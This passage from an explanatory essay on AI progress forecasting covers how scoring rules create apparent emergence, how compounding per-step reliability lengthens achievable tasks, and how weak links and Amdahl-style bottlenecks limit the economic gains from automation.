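A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the scorer gives credit only when all ten are right. The chance of credit is then *q*^10.

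| Each part right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When the reliability of each part rises by 20 points, and then by 20 more, the score goes from almost nothing to 2.8 percent and then to 35 percent. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose in much the same way from their extrapolated 2024 value, which is compatible with steady improvement in the separate skills that a project requires. This isn't proof of such improvement, because freelance projects don't divide neatly into ten independent parts.

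Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions.

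Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and users may get nothing from a model until it crosses the threshold. The 2023 paper showed that many of the jumps had measurable precursors, but how useful those precursors are for prediction remains an open question.

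Repeated sampling is the most direct way to detect rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but ten thousand attempts should yield about ten successes. Shengding Hu and colleagues used this method in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, first released in 2023. They measured very low success rates in small models and used them to closely predict how well a larger model would write code before they trained it. They also found a task on which improvement sped up even under this finer measurement, so scoring rules don't explain every jump.

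Work from 2025 extended these methods and showed their limits. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer and colleagues modelled how success rates vary from problem to problem, which let them forecast the results of many repeated attempts with a hundredth or less of the usual computation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used the rates of unwanted behaviour in a small set of queries to predict the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many queries. Both methods forecast what a given model will do when people use it more, which is easier than forecasting what the next model will do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed published attempts at the harder problem of predicting test performance from scale. Performance followed a predictable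 trend in only 39 percent of cases, and small changes to the set-up could change the trend completely.

Researchers can now measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect, and many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly had been improving before ordinary tests could detect any success. Researchers still cannot reliably predict when a particular ability will start improving rapidly.

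Repeated sampling also needs a quick way to check answers. At a true pass rate of 0.1 percent, an analyst would need about a hundred attempts at each of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, or 24,000 in all, to collect 24 successes and estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. A program can check that many pieces of code quickly, but on this index three people judge each submission and take about 11 minutes each, so the judging would take nearly 14,000 hours. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work when human judges passed 6.25 percent. When the true rate is near zero, even a much smaller error would ruin the estimate. A judge that wrongly accepts one failure in a hundred would turn a true rate of 0.1 percent into a measured rate of 1.1 percent.

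### Straight on one scale, exponential on another

Progress across the same models can look nearly linear on one chart and steeply exponential on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has risen roughly in a straight line, apart from a faster stretch since 2024. Time horizons have grown exponentially over the same period. Both results can be right because of how the two measures are calculated.

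Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a percentage. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. METR's formula for the chance that a model completes a task is almost the same:

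chance of success = σ(α(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs and *h* is the model's time horizon. The logarithm of the horizon, ln *h*, has the same role as capability, *C*, in Epoch's formula. If ln *h* rises by the same amount every month, *h* grows exponentially. *C* and ln *h* roughly move together, and to that extent the two charts show the same progress on different vertical axes.

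Neither axis is obviously the true one. Test results show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on the curve the analyst assumes. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve because it is the usual choice, but other curves would fit the benchmarks about as well while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. IQ tests have the same weakness. Their makers scale the scores to follow a bell curve, so nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 115 to 130. On this argument, capability has no natural unit, and whether it is growing exponentially depends partly on how it is measured.

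Treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, so the gain between these two versions would exceed all the progress before it. One explanation is that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in time horizon.

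All scales that rank the models in the same order show the same model as better, the same improvements in the best model, and the same date for passing a given level. Forecasts also match if *C* is a linear function of ln *h*. In that case, extending a straight line on the capability index gives the same date for a week-long time horizon as extending the exponential in hours. Claims about acceleration are less reliable, because changing the scale can create or remove a bend in the curve, as can a new set of benchmarks that separates models more sharply.

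### Hours, dollars and cost

Some scales, such as hours of work and money, matter in their own right. Employers pay by the hour, so a system that can do twice as many hours of work has doubled in a sense that doesn't depend on a statistical convention. But this only supports claims about the unit itself. "The time horizon on software tasks doubles every seven months" is a statement about hours, and it can be true whether or not capability also doubles.

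The time a task takes people is a less useful measure of its difficulty for AI outside software. A time horizon is the task length at which success drops to half, so it exists only if success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where agents did as well or slightly better on projects that had taken people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet they fail at things a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. So the center decided against reporting a time horizon.

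Dollars have a true zero and are a familiar unit, but they can rank agents differently from the pass rate. Mazeika and colleagues added up what clients had paid for the projects each agent passed. Grok 4 passed five projects worth $858, while GPT-5 passed four worth $1,180. Manus led with $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. These totals also have a floor, because an agent earns nothing for work just below the standard. Measures of the whole economy have no fixed ceiling, but a fast-growing part can go unnoticed in them while it is small.

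Comparing costs is most informative when quality is the same. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainers of open-source software would accept a model's changes, Fable 5.2 scored 45.3 percent at its "High" setting, and the best result from the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 was 45.5 percent. Vonk notes that Fable cost roughly half as much per task. A buyer can benefit from that saving without deciding how much a higher score is worth, but a chart of the scores alone would not show it.

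## How slow-growing parts can produce a fast-growing whole

How slow parts affect a total depends on whether the parts add up, multiply, or form a sequence of steps that must all succeed.

### Sums

A total's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by each part's share of the total. Suppose one part makes up 90 percent of the total and grows by 1 percent a year, and the other makes up 10 percent and grows by 50 percent a year. The total then grows by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 percent in the first year. It grows faster the following year because the second part now has a larger share.

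A more extreme case starts with a constant 100 and adds a part that begins at 0.1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Constant part | Doubling part | Total | Total's growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 3.2 | 103.2 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 100 | 12.8 | 112.8 | 11% |
| 10 | 100 | 102.4 | 202.4 | 51% |
| 14 | 100 | 1,638.4 | 1,738.4 | 94% |

After five years the total is up about 3 percent, which few people would notice. It has doubled after ten years and exceeds 1,700 after fourteen. The constant part has almost no effect on the outcome. If it grew by 2 percent a year instead, the doubling part would overtake it only three and a half months later than if it stayed constant.

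The total's growth rate climbs from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent, although neither part's growth rate rises. On a log scale the total curves upward, just as superexponential growth does. The curve bends because the fast part is replacing the slow one, but an analyst who sees only the total could easily conclude that one of the parts is accelerating. This kind of acceleration ends once the total grows as fast as its fastest part.

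The example depends on fourteen uninterrupted doublings. If the doubling part levelled off at 50, the total would never pass 150. The example also assumes that more of one part can make up for less of another, and the arithmetic is different for parts that cannot replace one another.

### Products

When a total is the product of several factors, their growth rates roughly add. Two factors that grow by 3 and 4 percent a year give a product that grows by 7.12 percent, slightly more than the sum because each factor's growth also applies to the other's. At high rates, it is easier to multiply the yearly growth multipliers.

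*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies three growth rates to estimate how fast the computing power behind AI is growing. It estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and that investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, so "effective compute" grows about elevenfold a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

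Hardware is the slowest-growing of the three factors, but it doesn't limit the growth of the other two. If chips stopped improving and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year. But errors in the estimates also multiply. The product would be about 5.8 if all three yearly factors were 20 percent lower, and about 19.4 if they were 20 percent higher.

A shrinking part can hold back a product more than it can a sum. If one factor doubles every year while another halves, their product stays constant, and if any factor falls to zero, the whole product does too.

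### Five straight lines multiplied together

The product of several factors can grow very fast even when none of them grows exponentially. For example, a retail chain's daily revenue is the number of shops, times the hours each shop opens, times the customers per hour, times the items per customer, times the price per item. If each of these five factors grows linearly and triples in ten years, revenue grows 3^5 = 243-fold. That is an average of 73 percent a year, while each factor averages about 12 percent.

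This growth is polynomial, not exponential. After *t* years each factor is 1 + 0.2*t* times its starting value, so revenue has grown by a factor of (1 + 0.2*t*)^5. Because each factor rises by a fixed amount every year, its percentage growth falls over time, and so does the percentage growth of revenue.

| Year | Product of five linear factors | Its growth over the next year | Steady growth of 73% a year |
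|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 149% | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 61% | 16 |
| 10 | 243 | 38% | 243 |
| 20 | 3,125 | 22% | 59,049 |
| 40 | 59,049 | 12% | 3.5 billion |

A forecaster who assumed steady growth of 73 percent a year, based on the first ten years, would predict a value for year 20 about 19 times the product's actual value. The product does not reach the predicted value until year 40.

The curve follows the growth equation that Viboud and colleagues fitted to epidemics, with *p* equal to 0.8. In general, multiplying *m* identical linear factors gives *p* = 1 − 1/*m*. Fifty factors would give 0.98, and the resulting curve would be very hard to distinguish from a true exponential. If the factors follow S-curves instead of straight lines, their product eventually levels off, as in some models of AI progress.

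Given enough time, data can reveal the difference, because the product of linear factors bends downward on a log scale. If an analyst takes ten evenly spaced measurements over the ten years, each with about 10 percent noise, and fits a parabola to their logarithms, the bend is about eight standard errors from zero. If the ten measurements cover only the first three years, the bend is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, although revenue has already grown tenfold. More noise also makes the bend harder to detect, and with typical errors of a factor of 1.5, it is only two standard errors from zero even after ten years of measurements.

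A downward bend on a log scale could also mean that growth is approaching a ceiling. Polynomial growth never stops, but its doubling time steadily lengthens. In the retail example, a doubling takes about nine months at the start, a little over two years by year 10 and almost four years by year 20. Growth near a ceiling levels off before the total can double again. It is usually more informative to plot the five factors separately on an ordinary chart, because five straight lines would reveal polynomial growth sooner than the curvature of their product would. Separate measurements also show limits that the total hides, such as when a shop has gone from opening eight hours a day to 24 and has no more hours to add.

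By contrast, when a linear factor multiplies an exponential one, the product's long-run growth rate is that of the exponential factor. Suppose one factor doubles every year while the other rises linearly from 1 to 3 in ten years, as before. The product grows by 140 percent in the first year, 113 percent in the eleventh and 104 percent in the forty-first, approaching the exponential factor's 100 percent. The linear factor still makes the product larger, but its threefold rise over ten years has only the same effect as about 19 months of doubling.

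### Repeated steps

Many tasks require a long series of steps to all go right. The probability of finishing such a task is the product of the probabilities of getting each step right, and a longer task has more of these factors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this to argue that shrinking gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

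As with the ten-part answers that Schaeffer and colleagues considered, a model that gets each step right with independent probability *p* gets all *H* steps right with probability *p*^*H*. To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set *p*^*H* = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(0.5), so

*H* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Task length at 50% success | Steps gained from the last two points |
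|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | – |
| 92% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 94% | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| 96% | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| 98% | 34.3 | 17.3 |

Equal gains of two points lengthen the achievable task from about 7 steps to 34, and the last two points add more than the first six. Near 100 percent, *H* is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − *p*, so going from 96 to 98 percent halves the error rate and doubles the length. Another two points would make the length infinite, so steady gains in accuracy produce hyperbolic growth and must slow before reaching 100 percent.

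For task length to grow exponentially, the error rate only has to halve at regular intervals. Starting from 90 percent accuracy, doubling the task length three times requires successive gains of 4.9, 2.5 and 1.3 percentage points. On a chart of accuracy, progress would seem to be running out, even though task length doubled each time. But the formula only converts a trend in errors into a trend in length, so it gives no reason to expect that errors will keep halving.

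Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the continuous version of the same idea to METR's tasks. He assumed an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord found that this simple model can explain agents' results on METR's research-engineering tasks.

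The tasks a model can complete are much shorter when people need it to succeed more than half the time. If the steps in a task are independent, the task length at 90 percent success is always between a sixth and a seventh of the length at 50 percent. Both lengths double together, however, so requiring higher reliability delays the date at which a model can do a given task but doesn't change the growth rate.

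### Testing the formula

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep performing a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model attempted 100 different sequences. In the main experiment, the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

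All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. By the formula, its accuracy averaged at most 95.5 percent per turn. Larger models went considerably more turns before making a mistake than smaller ones, although most were about equally accurate on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size shrank as models grew.

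Most of the difficulty came from combining the operations. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, and their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same Qwen3 models can reliably maintain a written counter that goes up by one each turn. The accuracy *p* therefore depends on the kind of step, and a model's *p* for one task may be a poor guide to its *p* for another.

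Accuracy also fell as the task went on, although the formula assumes that *p* is constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so length alone explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may be because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

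Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Asking models to recheck their work gave mixed results, while deleting older turns from the history helped.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did much better. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward steers these models toward success instead of continuing the pattern of errors. They also note that the record leaves out the models' earlier reasoning, so each turn starts relatively fresh.

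In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words in a single turn and asked for the final sum. They looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could handle no more than six words. The leading models of 2025 varied widely in how long a list they could handle when they reasoned in writing.

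| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet by the formula their accuracy per step differs by less than 0.2 percentage points. The two models would have looked equally good on a short test. The implied accuracies are averages, since a model can add the numbers in any order. Each result is based on only 20 to 50 attempts.

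### When one error leads to another

Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that steps are independent, but its effect on *H* is smaller than it might seem. The formula counts a task as failed after the first mistake, so later mistakes don't change the result. They matter in practice because many real tasks allow an agent to notice a mistake and fix it.

*H* does depend on how the error rate changes during a task. If the chance of a first mistake at each step rises in proportion to the number of steps already done, halving that chance at every step lengthens the achievable task by 41 percent instead of doubling it. If the chance falls as the task goes on, halving it more than doubles the length. The same improvement in reliability can therefore produce different trends in task length.

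In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 attempts by AI agents at real work in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators had marked every step of the software engineering and computer use attempts as correct or incorrect.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per attempt | 28 | 33 |
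| Chance of an error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of an error after an error | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Tasks solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

An error made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. If the first mistake always caused failure, agents with the error rates seen after correct steps would complete half of software engineering tasks about 23 steps long and half of computer-use tasks about 13 steps long. They would complete about 43 percent of 28-step software tasks and 17 percent of 33-step computer tasks. Accounting for the observed recoveries raises these figures to about 84 and 32 percent. These estimates are probably too high, because Rahman and colleagues found that problems built up gradually in about 43 percent of failed attempts, with no single decisive mistake.

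The formula omits recovery, which roughly doubles the success rate in both cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of work to feedback. Software agents overlooked most of their mistakes, but failing tests and error messages exposed them. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but had less help fixing it. Developers can therefore help agents complete longer tasks by improving the checks around them, even if accuracy per step stays the same.

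The experiments support the general point that small gains in reliability can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish, but they don't justify using the formula to forecast how much longer those tasks will be.

### Logarithmic returns on exponential inputs

Conversely, inputs that grow exponentially can produce a result that grows only linearly. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

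Write intelligence as *I* = *a* + *b* ln(*R*), where *R* is resources, and let resources grow exponentially, so that *R* = *R*₀*e*^(*kt*). Then

*I* = *a* + *b* ln(*R*₀) + *bkt*,

which is a straight line in time with slope *bk*. This is the usual basis for saying that AI progress is linear. Returns diminish steeply, since each step costs ten times as much as the one before, but spending grows fast enough to keep the steps coming at regular intervals.

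Benchmark data fit this description fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the best models' capability rose in an almost straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, even though the calculation used no information about dates or computing power. However, a new way of using computing power, such as reasoning, can evidently change the slope. On the index's current scale, Epoch AI reports a gain of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

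The same progress is still exponential when measured in hours. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. Genewein and colleagues therefore leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will lead to linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

Altman also wrote that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He did not conclude that progress would feel slow. Whether the investment keeps paying off depends on how fast value rises with intelligence. Suppose value is proportional to *e*^(*cI*), and choose units in which *I* = ln(*R*). Value is then proportional to *R*^*c*. If *c* is greater than one, doubling the resources more than doubles the value, and investors have a reason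 to continue. If *c* is less than one, each doubling of spending buys less than twice the value, and further spending eventually stops being worthwhile. Altman gave no measurement that would show which case holds, and his company depends on such investment. Even a very good return can't sustain the trend indefinitely, because spending that grows 2.5-fold a year is about 9,500 times as large after ten years.

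### What happens if spending slows

With logarithmic returns, slower growth in resources slows progress but doesn't stop it. The yearly gain in capability is proportional to *k*, the growth rate of resources, so halving *k* halves the gain.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reached the corresponding result for time horizons by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had trained every size with the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that relationship holds over time, halving the growth rate of computing power doubles the time horizon's doubling time, for example from seven months to fourteen.

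If investment stays at its current level instead of growing, the size of the slowdown depends heavily on where better algorithms come from. By the yearly factors of Genewein and colleagues, if chips keep improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold. On a log scale that is 62 percent of the former pace, so a seven-month doubling time becomes about eleven months.

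Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that computing power limits how many they can run. Slower growth in computing power then slows algorithmic progress in the same proportion, so the overall pace depends only on the growth of physical computing power. When that growth falls from 3.75-fold to 1.5-fold a year, progress drops to 31 percent of its former pace, and the doubling time becomes about 23 months. The assumption also rules out AI systems doing the research themselves and speeding it up without more hardware.

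Neither case is a plateau, because computing power keeps growing exponentially in both. If it grew only linearly, capability would grow logarithmically. For example, if computing power started at one unit and grew by one unit a year, the first addition would double the total. The tenth would raise it by only 10 percent, and capability would increase by about a seventh as much as in the first year.

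## How the slowest part can hold back the whole

When a job requires every part to be finished, fast parts cannot make up for a slow one. As the other parts speed up, the slowest part takes up a growing share of the total time.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this point in 1967 about machines with several processors. Processors can share some of a program's work, but the rest has to run in sequence. Suppose a fraction *f* of the running time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster. The job then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its old time, so

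speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

| Share that gets faster (*f*) | *s* = 2 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | Limit as *s* grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). Someone who makes half of a job a million times faster still waits about half as long as before. But the limit can also be high. If 95 percent of a project speeds up enormously, a month's work takes about a day and a half. Halving the slow share doubles the limit, so a slow share of 5 percent instead of 10 raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 20.

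The law also shows what an exponential improvement in one part does to the whole. If *s* doubles every year and *f* is 90 percent, the speed of the whole job after *t* years is

1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−*t*)) = 10/(1 + 9 × 2^(−*t*)).

This is exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10. The job runs 1.82 times as fast after one year, nearly five times as fast after three and 9.9 times as fast after ten. Anyone who had timed the slow part could have calculated that ceiling in advance.

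If the slow part gets 2 percent faster each year, the ceiling rises by 2 percent a year, and the whole job eventually improves at that rate too. The share *f* can also change. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster machines run bigger problems, in which the part that can be split among processors is usually a larger fraction of the work.

### Baumol's cost disease

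In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described a similar effect in whole economies, now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many hours of musicians' work to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories now make far more per hour. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

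A slow sector can hold back growth as well as raise prices. Suppose half of all workers make goods, half provide services, and people always want the two in the same proportion. If productivity in goods rises ninefold and productivity in services stays the same, Amdahl's formula gives a total gain of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/9) = 1.8. By then 90 percent of workers provide services, because so few are needed to make the goods. Further gains in goods productivity barely affect the total, even though they come as fast as before.

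### Weak links

The outcome depends on whether people keep wanting the slow part as it becomes more expensive. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It gives the percentage by which the relative use of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The standard formula for combining tasks is

*Y* = (α₁*Y*₁^ρ + α₂*Y*₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

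Here *Y* is total output, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and the α's are weights. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so an infinite amount of one task contributes zero to the sum in brackets, and the other tasks keep total output finite. If σ is one or more, an infinite amount of any task makes output infinite.

Economists call tasks with σ below one "weak links". The idea draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2010) used weak links to help explain why income per person is more than 50 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. In a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warned that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not necessarily the harms, which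 can come quickly.

When something becomes much cheaper, its share of total spending falls if σ is below one and rises if σ is above one. The price of computing power has fallen faster than that of almost anything else. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti take the fall as evidence that σ is below one. The earlier rise is a reason for some caution, because it shows that spending on a technology can rise for years even as its price falls, while people find new uses for it.

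### What infinite automation would be worth

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Call the output of those tasks *Y*∞ and the output of all the others *Y*₀, with weights α∞ and α₀. Before the change,

*Y*^ρ = α₀*Y*₀^ρ + α∞*Y*∞^ρ.

When *Y*∞ becomes infinite, its term drops to zero because ρ is negative. The new output is therefore α₀^(1/ρ)*Y*₀. In a competitive economy, the remaining tasks' share of total costs before the change was 1 − *s* = α₀(*Y*₀/*Y*)^ρ, where *s* is the share of the automated tasks. Dividing the new output by the old one gives (1 − *s*)^(1/ρ), or

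gain = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The unobservable weights cancel out, so the gain depends only on σ and a cost share that statisticians can measure. The table gives new output as a multiple of old output.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | A third of GDP | Half of GDP | 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 |
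| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Infinitely good software would raise GDP by about 1 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by only 6 percent even at σ = 0.75. The gain from making all cognitive work infinitely productive is much less certain. They roughly estimate that pay for this work makes up a third of GDP, and the gain ranges from 11 percent to more than a tripling of output. At σ = 0.9, output would rise 38-fold.

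Jones has since published an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which he now puts at half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the journal's managing editor. That figure matches σ = 0.2, so Jones appears to have raised his estimate of how much AI could automate and lowered his estimate of σ, leaving the estimated GDP gain almost unchanged.

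The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, which amounts to leaving the replaced workers idle. Suppose half of all labour is cognitive and a third of GDP goes to capital, as in Jones and Tonetti's example. If the replaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, those tasks would have twice the labour. At σ = 0.3, GDP would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19. Office workers would need time to become equally good electricians, so the gain over a decade or two would probably fall between those two figures. The gain is still finite, but 19 percent is closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate.

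### Measuring past automation

To estimate how fast automation might raise growth, Jones and Tonetti first studied the past, using official US data on output, labour and capital for private business as a whole and for five sectors. These data give total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. No agency records the share of tasks that machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimated how far machines had automated each one by various dates. For private business, the estimated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

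A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. If costs change smoothly, the firm gains nothing at the moment it switches. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti therefore split productivity growth into a baseline, which covers improvement in people and everything else, and a boost from machines:

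productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

In private business, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent. The baseline was at most −0.1 percent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti also calculated how much growth the economy would have lost if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, or after 1987 in sectors with shorter records.

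| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people (points per year, at least) | Growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
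| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The 87 percent figure illustrates how weak links work. If machines had kept improving only at the tasks they did in 1950, those tasks would have become so cheap that they hardly counted in total costs. Growth continued because firms kept finding more tasks for machines to do.

These measurements are uncertain. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate the error. Their January draft put the lead at 5 points or more. In *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of their February talk, Balsinde reports that automation accounted for around half of past growth.

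### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then built a model in which automation leads to more automation. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. New ideas improve machines a great deal and people only a little. As machines improve, firms give them more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. But ideas become harder to find as their stock grows, and the tasks still done by people hold back output. Jones and Tonetti set the parameters to match the US data from 1950 to 2023, with σ = 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 percent a year.

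Past data can't show whether machines will ever do every task, so the paper compares three scenarios. In one, machines take over every task by some date. In another, people always keep 3 percent of tasks. In the baseline, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

The first simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person starts at 2 percent a year and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. Growth eventually explodes in the full-automation version and falls to about 0.5 percent in the version where people keep some tasks, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

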